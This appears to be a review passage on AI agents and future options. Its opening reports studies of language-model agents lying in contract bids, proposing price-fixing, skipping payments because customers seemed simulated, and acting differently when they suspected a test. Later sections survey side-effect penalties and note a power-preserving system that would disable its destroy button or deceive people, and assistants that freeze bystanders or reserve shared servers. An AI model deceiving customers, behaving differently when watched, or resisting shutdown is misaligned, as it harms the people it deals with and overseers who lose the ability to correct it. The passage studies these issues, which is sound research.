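Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) did something similar in *Evolving Deception*, using agents that bid for contracts. In one of their 50 scenarios, a client wants a website within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder needs 21 days and the other needs $6,500, so neither can honestly meet the client's terms. GPT-4o plays both the client, who knows only what the bidders say, and an auditor, who compares their claims with the facts.

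Before revising their strategies, the six models, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of bids, though they were told only to emphasise their strengths. Each agent then reviewed a session and rewrote its strategy once. After that, between 90% and 98% of sessions contained a false claim, and GPT-5's success rate rose from 6% to 48%. The paper's title refers to evolution, which overstates a single revision, and deception was already so common that it could not increase much.

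Before revising their strategies, some agents received advice not to lie. Gemini won every contract with this advice in a smaller test of ten scenarios, but the auditor still found falsehoods in about 40% of its turns, so the result doesn't show that honest bidding wins contracts. In the original one-message contests, no model won more than 12% of the time in either bidder's position, although the client was supposed to pick one of the two. Most contests apparently had no winner, which makes the later improvement hard to interpret.

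In real life, the client would find out about the lie when the website wasn't ready for the launch. The experiment ends when the client chooses a bidder, so the bidders never have to deliver anything or find their next customer.

### Would agents treat real customers this way?

No real customers lost money in any of the four studies. Opus 4.6 recognized that it was in a simulation, and Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were simulated too. These models may not treat real customers the same way, just as people who bluff at poker don't necessarily lie to their friends.

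However, Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson pointed out that it isn't clear a model can reliably tell a simulation from a real business. An agent that cheats only in what it believes is a simulation will cheat real people whenever it mistakes a real business for one. Suspecting a simulation can also improve an agent's conduct. Opus 4.8 sometimes refused to collude because it thought the simulation might punish it, so it might have behaved worse if it hadn't expected punishment. The tests could therefore overstate or understate how badly the same agents would behave in real businesses.

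Instructions to do whatever it takes are another reason for caution, because an agent could reasonably read them as permission to use ruthless tactics. But they don't fully explain the agents' behavior, since all the agents in the Arena had to make more money than their rivals and they still behaved differently. Fable 5's norms limited what it would do for money, but not consistently. It called price-fixing unethical "even in a simulation" and later proposed it in the same run, yet it refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to get it to.

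These objections matter less for the other experiments. El and Zou told their models to stick to the facts, and deception still became more common in most cases. The agents in Pilgrim and colleagues' markets couldn't have been misbehaving to suit a test, because they didn't know how anyone was scoring them. Both studies have other weaknesses, though. El and Zou used small models, and they point out that real readers can check claims and punish false ones, which might teach a model not to make them. Pilgrim and colleagues deliberately set up their markets so that nobody checked anything.

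A model can also do well in its developer's tests and badly in somebody else's. Days before Andon Labs published its findings, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. The results needn't conflict because, according to TechFeed, Anthropic used standard auditing conditions, while the Arena combined a profit motive, competitors and weak supervision.

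### Harm that comes later

All four studies looked mainly at harm to other people, or at work that would be useless to a customer. None directly measured whether an agent had reduced its own future options. Vending-Bench runs for a year, but the score counts only the final balance, so an agent loses nothing if its customers and suppliers would refuse to deal with it in a second year. The agent is in the same position as Pigou's farm tenant whose lease is about to expire. Andon Labs could measure the loss by adding a second year and comparing an agent that keeps its old customers and suppliers with one that starts with new ones and the same money.

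Pilgrim and colleagues came closest to measuring this when they counted how many of the 20 original prompts still had descendants in the last round. The average was 6.7 in the neutral version and 5.1 in the market with fines, but only 1.3 in the market that charged for tokens. In eight of that market's ten runs, every surviving prompt descended from the same original prompt. Agents left the neutral version just as often, so turnover alone doesn't explain the difference.

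A population with so little variety might struggle if the market began to fine wrong answers. But each rewording creates new variety, so careful prompts might soon reappear. Pilgrim and colleagues could test this by changing the rules halfway through and counting how many rounds accuracy takes to recover.

Some agents also tried to limit their competitors' options. Fable 5 planned to make a rival depend on it for supplies so it could dictate the rival's prices. Opus 5 offered bulk discounts to rival operators if they followed its retail prices. They would have had cheaper stock but less freedom to compete for customers, who might then have paid more. Andon Labs' scores measure how much money each agent had at the end, but not what other options it still had.

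## Can an objective be made to protect future options?

A designer has to quantify future options before building an AI system to protect them. Economists have proposed measures of options since the 1970s, and the measures AI researchers have built into objectives are similar.

### Counting, flexibility and empowerment

The simplest measure is the number of options. In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, Pattanaik and Xu (1990) showed that anyone who accepts three plausible rules has to rank sets of options by counting, a principle they call naive. The first rule is that all sets with a single option are equally unfree. The second is that having two options offers more freedom than having either one alone. The third is that adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which set offers more freedom.

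Suppose one traveller can only take a train and another can only take a red bus. By the first rule, they are equally free. If a blue bus then becomes available to both, the last rule implies that they are still equally free, although the second can still travel only by bus. This happens because the last rule applies whether or not the new option resembles an existing one. Thorstad's example of the nine identical cubicles relies on the same weakness. Counting options also leaves out their quality, so two spoiled meals count for more than one good one.

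Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, started from people's choices between menus. Someone may prefer a menu with two dishes to a menu with either dish alone, and Kreps showed that such a person chooses as if she were uncertain about her future tastes. The economist Sadowski writes the value of a menu A as

V(A) = Σ π(s) × (the highest uₛ(x) for any x in A)

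where s is a possible future taste, π(s) is its probability and uₛ(x) is what dish x is worth to someone with that taste. Suppose a diner books a table today for Friday, when she is equally likely to want fish or steak. The dish she wants will be worth 10 to her and the other 4. A menu with only fish is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 4 = 7, and so is a menu with only steak. A menu with both is worth 10, and adding a second, identical steak leaves it at 10. She gains from choosing after she learns what she wants, which is also where the landowner's quasi-option value came from. But somebody has to supply the list of tastes and the values.

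Empowerment needs no such list. Alexander Klyubin and colleagues proposed it in 2005 as a measure of how much an agent's actions influence what it will perceive later. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, introduce the idea with a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even if they have no bottle to open. The formula is

empowerment = max I(A; S′)

where I(A; S′) is the information, in bits, that the action A gives about the next state S′. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. If every action has one certain result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach. Four actions that lead to four different states give 2 bits. If all four lead to the same state, the agent has 0 bits.

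Chance reduces empowerment. If an agent has two buttons, and each turns on a red or a green light with equal probability, the agent has 0 bits of empowerment because its choice of button doesn't affect the colour. Empowerment also depends on how many steps ahead it is measured. On an open grid, an agent that can move in four directions or stay put can reach 5 squares in one step (2.3 bits) and 13 in two (3.7 bits). In a corner, it can reach only 3 squares in one step and 6 in two.

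Salge and colleagues note that an agent maximising empowerment will not seek a goal that leaves it with little influence. Most proposals for AI systems therefore keep an ordinary task reward and add a term for preserving options.

### Penalties for lost options

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give such a system this reward at each step:

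task reward − β × d(current state, baseline state)

The baseline state is what the system's effects are compared with, d measures how far the current state falls short of it, and β is a weight the designer chooses. A flat ban on irreversible actions would stop a robot from breaking a vase, but also from breaking eggs to make an omelette. With a penalty, a large enough reward can still justify an irreversible action.

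One candidate for d is 1 if the system can't return to the baseline state and 0 if it can. A robot that has broken one vase would then already be paying the full penalty, so it would have no reason to spare another hundred. Krakovna and colleagues propose relative reachability instead:

d = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(baseline, s) − R(current, s), 0)

The sum covers every state s, and |S| is the number of states. In the simplest version, R(x, s) is 1 if the system can get from x to s and 0 if it can't. In the discounted version, a state N steps away contributes γᴺ, so making a state slower to reach counts as a partial loss.

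Suppose a robot can be in four places, and a vase is either whole or broken, which makes eight states. While the vase is whole, the robot can reach all eight, because it could break the vase later. Once the vase is broken, it can't reach the four states with a whole vase, so the measure d is 4/8 and the penalty is 0.5β. Going round the vase keeps all eight states reachable but reduces the robot's task reward by 0.2. The robot therefore goes round when 0.5β is more than 0.2, which means when β is above 0.4.

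If an omelette is worth 5 and breaking the eggs also puts half the states out of reach, the robot still makes the omelette as long as β is below 10. Any β between 0.4 and 10 gives the right behaviour in both cases, but a designer who knew neither figure could easily miss that range.

Relative reachability gives a larger penalty for breaking many vases than for breaking one, but each further vase adds less to the penalty. With two vases there are 16 states. Breaking the first puts 8 of them out of reach and breaking the second another 4, so the second adds only 0.25 to the penalty. The tenth of ten vases would add less than 0.001. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others. This might help, but someone would have to decide which states matter.

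A penalty for lost empowerment would miss the loss of an option if another replaced it. If a robot makes four states unreachable and four new ones reachable, its empowerment doesn't change, however valuable the lost states were.

### Protecting goals instead of states

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced the list of states with a set of auxiliary goals, which play much the same part as Kreps's future tastes. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the system

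task reward − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the system could still earn for auxiliary goal i after taking action a in state s, ∅ stands for doing nothing, and λ is the weight. Suppose the goals are putting flowers in the vase and standing at the window, and the robot could still earn 10 for each after doing nothing. Breaking the vase reduces the first value to 0 and leaves the second at 10. The penalty is λ × 10/20, or 0.5λ, so the robot goes around the vase when λ is above 0.4, just as before.

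The designers don't know the correct goal, or they would have written it into the reward. Turner and colleagues hoped that a system that could still pursue many other goals could probably pursue the correct one too, once someone specified it. Five randomly generated goals were enough in their small test environments.

The formula penalises gains as well as losses. This matters when a system is about to be switched off unless it disables the switch. Once it is off it can't pursue any goal, so disabling the switch raises all the Q values, and a penalty for losses alone would not discourage this. However, Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising gains can also discourage a system from making useful improvements.

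A third proposal rewards a system for what it could do next. In Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues' *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), the system gets a bonus at the end of its job of

β × Σ F(i) × Vᵢ(s)

where F(i) is the probability that the next task will be i, and Vᵢ(s) is γ raised to the number of steps the task would take from the final state s. (It also gets a small share of the bonus at earlier steps.) If the next task is equally likely to be any of the eight states in the vase example, and γ is close to 1, the bonus is about β with the vase whole and 0.5β with it broken. The difference is again 0.5β. A reward for being able to return to the starting state is a special case, in which that return is the only possible future task.

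### What should the system compare itself with?

All these measures depend on a baseline, and a badly chosen one can make a system do harm it would not have done without the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues showed this in 2018 with gridworlds, simple games on a small board of squares.

In one example, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a customer, who eats it. A robot has to reach a square elsewhere on the board, and the sushi isn't in its way. Once the customer has eaten, states with uneaten sushi can no longer be reached, and if the baseline is the starting state, the robot is penalized for this. It can avoid the penalty by taking the dish off the belt. The simple future-task bonus has the same effect, because no later task can use sushi that somebody has eaten.

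The natural correction is to compare the current state with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing from the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the robot is no longer penalized for it. But in another gridworld, the robot is rewarded for taking a vase off a belt before it falls off the end and breaks. If the robot had done nothing, the vase would be broken. After the rescue, states with a broken vase take longer to reach, so the discounted measure penalizes the robot at every step. To avoid further penalties, the robot collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt.

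Comparing each action with doing nothing for just that step removes both problems. The robot is penalized for an effect only once, when it causes it, and gains nothing by undoing the rescue. This stepwise baseline needs an addition to handle delayed harm. If a robot drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole at the next step, and by the time it lands, it would break even if the robot did nothing, so the comparison misses the harm. The system therefore has to simulate the later effects of both acting and doing nothing.

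In 2020 Krakovna and colleagues found a case that this addition doesn't fix. A robot has to open the front door to go to the shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The robot receives a penalty for the predicted breakage when it opens the door. After that, the vase breaking is the default outcome, so the robot gets no reward for closing the door.

They recommended going back to a comparison with never having acted, which gives the robot a reason to close the door. But it also gives the robot a reason to put the rescued vase back on the belt, because both actions restore what would have happened without it. To encourage only the first, a designer has to specify which changes were the purpose of the task, which is part of the work the penalty was supposed to make unnecessary.

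To prevent interference, the 2020 method counts a future task only to the extent that it would have been possible by default. When outcomes are certain, the system gets credit for the smaller of what it can still achieve on that task and what it could have achieved after doing nothing. Saving the sushi therefore earns no extra credit. Krakovna and colleagues proved that in a world without chance events, this credit alone never gives a system a reason to depart from the default.

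But "doing nothing" may be dangerous or hard to define. If an AI system driving on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes. The system would therefore not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car, because doing nothing would have spilled it too. A better default would be to keep following the road, but a designer would need to define a similar default for every kind of task.

### Results from gridworlds and SafeLife

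In the 2018 tests, relative reachability and attainable utility with the stepwise baseline avoided the unwanted behaviour in all three main gridworlds. The measure based only on whether the system could return to the baseline failed whenever a task required moving a box irreversibly, because it penalised every way of moving the box equally. For each penalty, though, the researchers chose the weight that gave the best hidden score, which included safety, and a designer who had such a score could have used it as the reward.

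Turner and colleagues tested their method in five gridworlds, and only the full version passed all of them. A version that penalised only losses disabled the off switch. Another, which used the starting state as its baseline, blocked a moving pallet. A third, which used never acting as its baseline, rescued a vase from a belt and then put it back.

The 2020 experiments used a more realistic method for choosing the weight, which was to take the largest value that still let the system do its task. The table gives the average number of unwanted acts per game.

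| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | One box | Two boxes | Three boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks without a baseline, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | not feasible |
| Future tasks with a baseline, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | not feasible |
| Future tasks with a baseline, approximate | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

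The exact method ran out of memory with three boxes on a small board. A neural network that estimated the values could handle that game, but the system still left about one box in three stuck.

Wainwright and Eckersley's *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) offered a harder test, a game built on Conway's Game of Life. Cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours, so a small disturbance can spread. The system earns points for making or removing patterns of certain colours. Disturbing green patterns doesn't affect its points, but the side-effect score measures how much it has disturbed them.

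In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) applied attainable utility preservation to SafeLife with a single auxiliary goal, which a neural network generated from random exploration. They compared this method with the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects, as a share of the unpenalised system's | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Making patterns, easy version | 28% | slightly higher |
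| Making patterns among more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Making patterns with random growth | 39% | 111% |
| Removing patterns | about 75% | about the same |

The 28% figure may make the method look better than it is. In separate runs on the easy task, the same settings left just over half of the side effects. Turner and colleagues also tested each system on the levels it had trained on. When they raised the weight far enough, the system stopped moving.

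A simple penalty for any change from the starting state led to fewer side effects than attainable utility preservation in the three tasks without random growth, where the green patterns stayed as they were unless the system disturbed them. With random growth, the system trained with the simple penalty wandered and usually earned no reward. Attainable utility preservation is therefore most useful in environments that change on their own, as almost all real ones do.

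### Language-model agents

*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that research on the side effects of language-model agents has mostly measured risky behaviour in evaluations, without changing what the agent aims at. A few experiments have gone further, but none described here penalises an agent for putting states or goals out of reach, though unpublished work may have done so.

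The original measures are hard to transfer to settings such as an office. Relative reachability compares pairs of states, and just 20 yes-or-no facts about an office's files and bookings give about a million possible states and a trillion pairs. Attainable utility preservation doesn't compare pairs, but the agent still needs a good estimate of how well it could pursue each auxiliary goal after every action. Some recent work keeps the older setting. For example, *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) reuses the stepwise baseline for agents that estimate the value of imagined future states.

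The closest attempt with language models is Overman and Bayati's *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (May 2026), which uses the form of Turner's penalty. The main agent scores each possible action for usefulness. Several weaker models, the overseers, then score the same actions. The penalty for an action is the total difference between the overseers' scores for it and their scores for a cautious baseline action. The system takes the action with the highest usefulness minus λ times the penalty.

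Overman and Bayati don't fix λ in advance. After each step it changes by

η × (loss − α)

where the loss is 1 if the action caused an avoidable violation and 0 if it didn't, α is the violation rate the designer will accept, and η sets the speed of adjustment. With α at 0.10 and η at 0.1, λ rises by 0.09 after a violation and falls by 0.01 after a clean step, so it stays level when one step in ten is a violation. They proved that the long-run rate can't exceed the target, provided the baseline action is always safe, the overseers' scores separate every other action from it, and the system learns of each violation.

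They tested this on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventure games in which players can often get ahead by lying, stealing or hurting people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as overseers, each concerned with one matter such as honesty or harm. These are the results from one game, averaged over ten runs of 100 steps:

| Method | Violation rate | Reward |
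|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the baseline action | 0% | 35.0 |

With the 15% target, the agent committed about two fifths fewer violations without losing reward. Stricter targets reduced reward. The realised rates were also close to the targets in a coding test. But in the games, another Sonnet 4.5 call identified the violations and so determined the baseline action. Any kind of violation that model failed to recognise would therefore affect both the penalty and the measured result. Overman and Bayati also warn that controlling an average rate is a poor defence against rare catastrophes.

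The main limitation for protecting future options is that the overseers judge whether an action is honest or harmful, not what the agent or anyone else could still do afterwards. An action that closed off many options would pass if all five overseers thought it was as decent as the baseline.

Two other experiments penalised particular harms. *RLVP* (2026) trained agents that run commands on a computer, rewarding the outcome and penalising destructive steps such as deleting a database. Harmful actions fell about sixfold and the agents took more productive actions, so they weren't just being passive, but the small model used rarely completed its tasks with or without the penalty. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), agents could do favours for one another that sometimes damaged the work of an absent team. A penalty cut the share of risky favours that did harm from 43.9% to 24.1%, but the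 share of favours granted also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%. Both penalties require someone to identify the harm beforehand, a requirement that the measures of options were meant to avoid.

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses reversibility to decide which actions to block. Before an agent changes a booking or a customer record, the program searches a hand-written list for steps that would undo the change. It scores the whole sequence from 0 to 1 by its least reversible step, and blocks the action if the score is below 0.80. If a cancellation fee lowered the score for cancelling a flight to 0.7, the agent couldn't cancel it even if the customer had asked it to. As in the omelette problem, a fixed threshold takes no account of what the action is worth.

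The results are consistent with that weakness. The average task score rose in 8 of the 18 combinations of six models and three kinds of customer service. Four of the weaker models improved on airline tasks, by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score of gpt-oss-120B, one of the stronger models, fell from 0.46 to 0.21 on retail tasks. Kang and colleagues caution that these scores don't directly measure how much harm the program prevented.

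### The system's options and other people's

In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner describes his results as being about how pursuing one goal affects the agent's own ability to pursue others. Relative reachability and the future-task bonus also concern the agent's own options, so they protect people's options only to the extent that the two overlap. They overlap in the case of a broken vase, because neither the agent nor anyone else can put flowers in it any more.

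Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation differ when a system takes something for itself. In the earlier example, an AI agent can reserve all four servers it shares with a researcher. The agent loses no options, so relative reachability gives a penalty of zero. Attainable utility preservation does penalise the agent's gain. If the auxiliary goals are running each of the four kinds of job, the agent's chance of success at each rises from 7/8 to 1. The penalty is then λ(1/8)/(7/8), or about 0.14λ, with no term for the researcher's much larger loss.

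The measures also depend on what the system can do. A robot that locks a room and keeps the only key can still reach every state it could before, but the people who live there can't. A robot that could rebuild a vase from its pieces would be penalized little for breaking it, even if it never intended to repair it.

Measuring the system's options has a reasonable defence. Turner and colleagues were thinking of designers who discover a mistake and then give the system a better goal. If the designers can still redirect the system, they can have it do anything it is able to do, so preserving its options also preserves theirs. This works for people who control the system, as long as they keep control, but does nothing for a neighbour or a customer who can't give it instructions.

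Measuring a person's empowerment instead of the system's would not be enough either. A control panel that lets someone choose among 1,024 screen colours gives her 10 bits of empowerment, while one that lets her choose among four meals gives her 2. If all she wants is dinner, the meal panel is more useful to her. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove that an assistant that maximises a person's empowerment can prefer to give her choices like the colours, however little they help her get anything she might want.

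## Whose options and welfare should an AI system protect?

An AI system that penalises itself for losing its own options can still take options away from other people. To prevent this, its designer has to include those people in the objective, for example by measuring their expected welfare or the options they still have. The designer also has to decide how much weight to give a bystander compared with the user who pays for the system.

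### Rewarding a robot for what it leaves behind

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, chose other people's expected welfare. In their simplest version, a robot does its job and leaves, and then others use the same space. At every step but the last, the robot receives α₁ times its own reward. At the last step it receives

α₁ × (its own reward) + γ × α₂ × Σ P(V) × V(s′)

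Here s′ is the state the robot leaves behind, V(s′) is one estimate of how much reward somebody could expect from then on, and P(V) is the probability that this estimate is right. The formula sums over estimates because the designer doesn't know who will come next or what they will want. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues call α₁ and α₂ caring coefficients. The robot ignores everybody else if α₂ is 0, and ignores its own reward if α₁ is 0.

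In another version everyone acts at once, and the robot gets a share of the others' reward at every step. The researchers tested this in a simulated workshop where a robot and another worker each have to make a box. Each needs wood, a hammer and the only key to the factory, and the other worker loses 100 points if it can't finish. The robot's own reward has a weight of 1.

| Weight on the other worker (α₂) | Robot's reward | Other worker's reward | Total |
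|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| 0.011 to 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

A robot that gives almost no weight to the other worker's points leaves with the key. Returning it would lower the robot's score by 1 point and prevent the other worker from losing 90, so the robot returns it if the weight is above 1/90. If the weight is above 1, the robot waits and lets the other worker use the key first, which only moves 8 points from the robot to the other worker.

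A high weight on one agent's welfare can also harm someone else. In another example, three agents walk to an exit, and the shortest path crosses a garden whose owner loses 20 whenever someone walks through. The robot gives itself and the third agent a weight of 1. If the owner's weight is 0, the robot crosses the garden, and if it is 1, the robot goes round. If it is 10, the owner's loss of 20 counts as 200, so the robot also spends 50 on a fence to keep people out, which forces the third agent to take the longer path.

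The fence example also shows why the scale of each person's reward matters. If the designer had recorded the owner's loss as 200 instead of 20, the robot would have built the fence at a weight of 1. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge this old problem of comparing one person's gains with another's but don't offer a way to set the weights.

Adding up everyone's expected reward can also favour the majority. In a third example, agents play with a doll and leave it for whoever comes next. A robot that maximises the average expected reward leaves the doll near most of the others. If it considers only the worst case, it leaves the doll where the longest walk any agent might face is as short as possible. If it gets no credit for improvements but loses reward for making anyone worse off, it leaves the doll where it was.

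Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also propose a rule based only on the worst-off agent, an idea associated with the philosopher John Rawls. It differs from the worst-case rule when the designer is uncertain. Suppose an action will certainly make Ann lose 2 points and has a 1% chance of making Ben lose 10. The worst-case rule uses Ben's possible loss of 10. The worst-off rule first averages over the possible outcomes for each agent, which gives Ben an expected loss of 0.1, so it uses Ann's loss of 2.

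All these rules require estimates of what other people value, which the researchers supplied in advance in the experiments. The version that adds its reward or penalty at the end can also give a robot a reason never to finish, because the robot can avoid a penalty for harming others by not reaching the last step. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues proved that this can't happen if the robot has some way to finish, every step gives it a negative reward, and it doesn't discount future rewards.

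### Helping one person at another's expense

A designer who can't estimate what people value could have an assistant keep its user's options open instead. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, studied what happens to a bystander when an assistant does this. They measure each person's empowerment in bits, as before, but for a given pattern of behaviour instead of the most favourable one. The loss to the bystander is

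D = J(reference assistant) − J(actual assistant)

where J is her empowerment added up over time, with later steps discounted. The assistant disempowers her if D is above zero. The reference assistant in their experiments acts at random.

Suppose a bystander can go left into one room or right into another. She has 1 bit of empowerment. If the assistant blocks one door, so that she ends up in the same room whatever she does, she has 0 bits. She would also have 0 bits if the assistant carried her to one room or the other regardless of what she did. A measure based only on which rooms she might end up in would miss the second loss.

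Yang and colleagues also prove a condition for disempowerment. Suppose some actions help the user but each lose the bystander at least 0.2 bits, and an assistant takes five more of these actions than the reference assistant would. The bystander loses at least 1 bit, so she is worse off overall unless the assistant's other effects give her at least 1 bit back. This follows almost directly from the definition, so experiments are needed to establish how often disempowerment happens.

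Their test suite, Disempower-Grid, generates 5-by-5 grids with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander walk towards goals, and whenever either reaches a goal, a new goal appears. Some assistants learned to maximise the user's empowerment over the next three steps, and others learned to infer the user's goal and help with it. Neither objective included the bystander. Each row below covers 100 layouts and gives the share in which the assistant disempowered the bystander.

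| What the assistant can do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The figures range from 27% to 96%, but all except the 96% are less alarming than they look. Yang and colleagues count any drop in a bystander's empowerment, however small, so an assistant that was as likely to raise it as to lower it would score 50%. Five of the eight figures are within 11 points of that.

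The 96% has a different explanation. Some assistants can freeze the bystander in place for three steps at a time. Yang and colleagues suggest that the assistant that infers the user's goal treated her movements as noise that interfered with its task, so it froze her when she tried to move near the user. The other assistant assumes the bystander moves at random when it calculates the user's empowerment. That calculation already accounts for her getting in the way, so the assistant has less reason to freeze her.

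That explains why freezing didn't raise the rate under the empowerment objective. Freezing may not have lowered the rate either, since the drop from 31% to 27% is small enough to be chance. A reference assistant that acts at random would presumably also freeze the bystander sometimes, which would make the actual assistant look better by comparison.

The assistants did harm in other ways too. One that could push boxes but not pull them ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the game. In another layout, a box trapped the bystander in a corner from the start, and the assistant left her there because the user never needed to reach that corner. This counts as disempowerment even though the assistant did nothing to her, because a random assistant would sometimes have moved the box. Someone who thinks an assistant owes strangers no help would want a baseline other than the random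 assistant.

The obvious remedy is to add the bystander to the objective. In a separate set of 110 layouts, an assistant that maximised the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106. Yang and colleagues then had it maximise the equally weighted sum of both people's empowerment. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of those 106 layouts and didn't change significantly in the rest. The bystander also reached her goals more often, but the user reached her own goals less often.

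The user might reasonably object to paying for an assistant like that, because with ten bystanders and equal weights, she would count for only one eleventh of its objective. The assistant would also have to know what each bystander can do, which Yang and colleagues consider unrealistic in many settings.

### Counting everyone's options

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, include everybody from the start but don't simply add up everyone's options. Their system considers a wide range of goals that each person might have, without trying to find out what she actually wants. For each goal, it estimates C, the probability that she would reach the goal if she wanted it. Each step she needs reduces C by a discount factor. The system bases this estimate on a model of how people behave, including their mistakes and what they expect of one another.

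The system then calculates each person's individual power:

I = log₂ Σ C²

Heitzig and Potham's measure squares a person's probability of reaching each of her possible goals, adds the squares, and takes the base-2 logarithm of the sum. The exponent can be any number above 1, but they argue for 2. Someone who is sure of reaching whichever of four goals she chooses has log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If she would succeed only half the time at each, she has log₂(4 × ¼), or 0 bits. Squaring therefore favours options that people can rely on.

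The next step combines everyone's individual power into an aggregate:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

The number ξ (xi) sets how strongly the objective penalizes inequality. With ξ at 1, the aggregate for two people with 2 bits each is −log₂(¼ + ¼) = 1. If one person has all 4 bits and the other has 0, the aggregate falls to −log₂(1/16 + 1), or about −0.09. The aggregate cannot rise above 0 while one person has 0 bits, however much power the other gains.

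Long-term power extends this to the future:

L = −log₂ E[(Σ γᵏ 2^(−ηPₖ))^ρ]

Pₖ is the aggregate k steps from now, and E is the average over possible futures. The parameters η (eta) and ρ (rho) set how strongly the objective penalizes uneven and uncertain futures. If both are 1, there is almost no discounting, and the future is known and lasts two periods, an aggregate of 2 in each period gives a long-term score of 1. An aggregate of 4 followed by 0 gives about −0.09, so a good period doesn't make up for one in which people can do almost nothing.

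This objective protects the researcher who shares four servers with an AI agent. Suppose the agent works for a user, and each person's possible goals are to run one of four kinds of job or none. Each person can always run none and has a 7 in 8 chance of being able to run any given kind of job, which gives each about 2 bits. If the agent reserved every server, the user would have 2.3 bits and the researcher 0. The aggregate would fall from 1.02 to −0.26, so the agent should leave the servers alone.

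Heitzig and Potham (2025) set ξ to 1 in an earlier version of the work, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, so that no gain to one other person could justify taking away somebody's last choice between two things. But gains to two other people can justify it. If three people have 1 bit of power each, the aggregate is −0.58. Reducing one of them to 0 and raising the others to 3 bits each raises the aggregate to −0.32. To protect a person's last choice against gains to a million others, ξ would have to be about 20, and the objective would then depend almost entirely on the person with the least power.

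### When protecting people's power goes wrong

Heitzig and Potham themselves report several awkward results, including that the system may prevent its own destruction. If it helps a person reach more goals, destroying it would reduce her power permanently, whereas pausing it would reduce her power only temporarily. In one calculation, a person has 100 bits of power with the system's help and 90 without. The system disables its destroy button unless it estimates that she is very unlikely to press it. It leaves the pause button working if it estimates that she will press it less than about once in 11 steps.

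This calculation relies on the system's own estimate of how useful it is. A faulty system that overestimated its usefulness would have more reason to disable the buttons, just when people most needed them. Heitzig and Potham reply that such behaviour occurs only when it increases people's power as the objective measures it, so it may not be undesirable. Their reply depends on the measure and the system's model of the world being right. They recognise that either could be wrong, so their system favours actions with higher scores but doesn't always take the highest-scoring one.

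The system may also mislead people about one another. Suppose two neighbours would each help to repair a shared path if they expected the other to turn up, but neither expects this. If the system tells each that the other has already agreed, both will come and repair the path. They can then reach more places, so the objective rewards the lie. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising any gap between what people believe about one another and what the system predicts. Designers would have to add this penalty separately, because the measure of power doesn't include it.

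Other results are more reassuring. The system would usually ask for confirmation before doing something irreversible, so that a person who gave an order by mistake could take it back. With a 10% chance of a mistake and a small penalty for delay, it would ask once. Heitzig and Potham also expect it to share resources fairly evenly and to follow social norms that help people reach their goals, though they argue only informally for the point about norms.

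The experimental evidence is slight. In the 2025 test, a robot on a small board fetched a key, unlocked a door and moved aside so that a person could pass. It did this in all five training runs without any information about where she wanted to go. The board had only one person on it, so the test couldn't show how the robot would divide power between people. The 2026 paper contains no new experiment of this kind.

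### Is it better to protect options or welfare?

Heitzig and Potham took inspiration from the economist Amartya Sen's capability approach, which judges how well people are doing by what they are able to do and be. Sen compares a person who is fasting with one who is starving. A measure of how much each had eaten would treat them alike, even though the person fasting could eat and the person starving could not.

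One argument for protecting options is that people often adapt to hardship. A person who has never been able to leave her village may say she is content there, so a system that maximised reported satisfaction would have little reason to build a road. It could even raise its score by persuading people to want less. A system that protects options would count the road as a benefit whether or not she had thought to ask for one.

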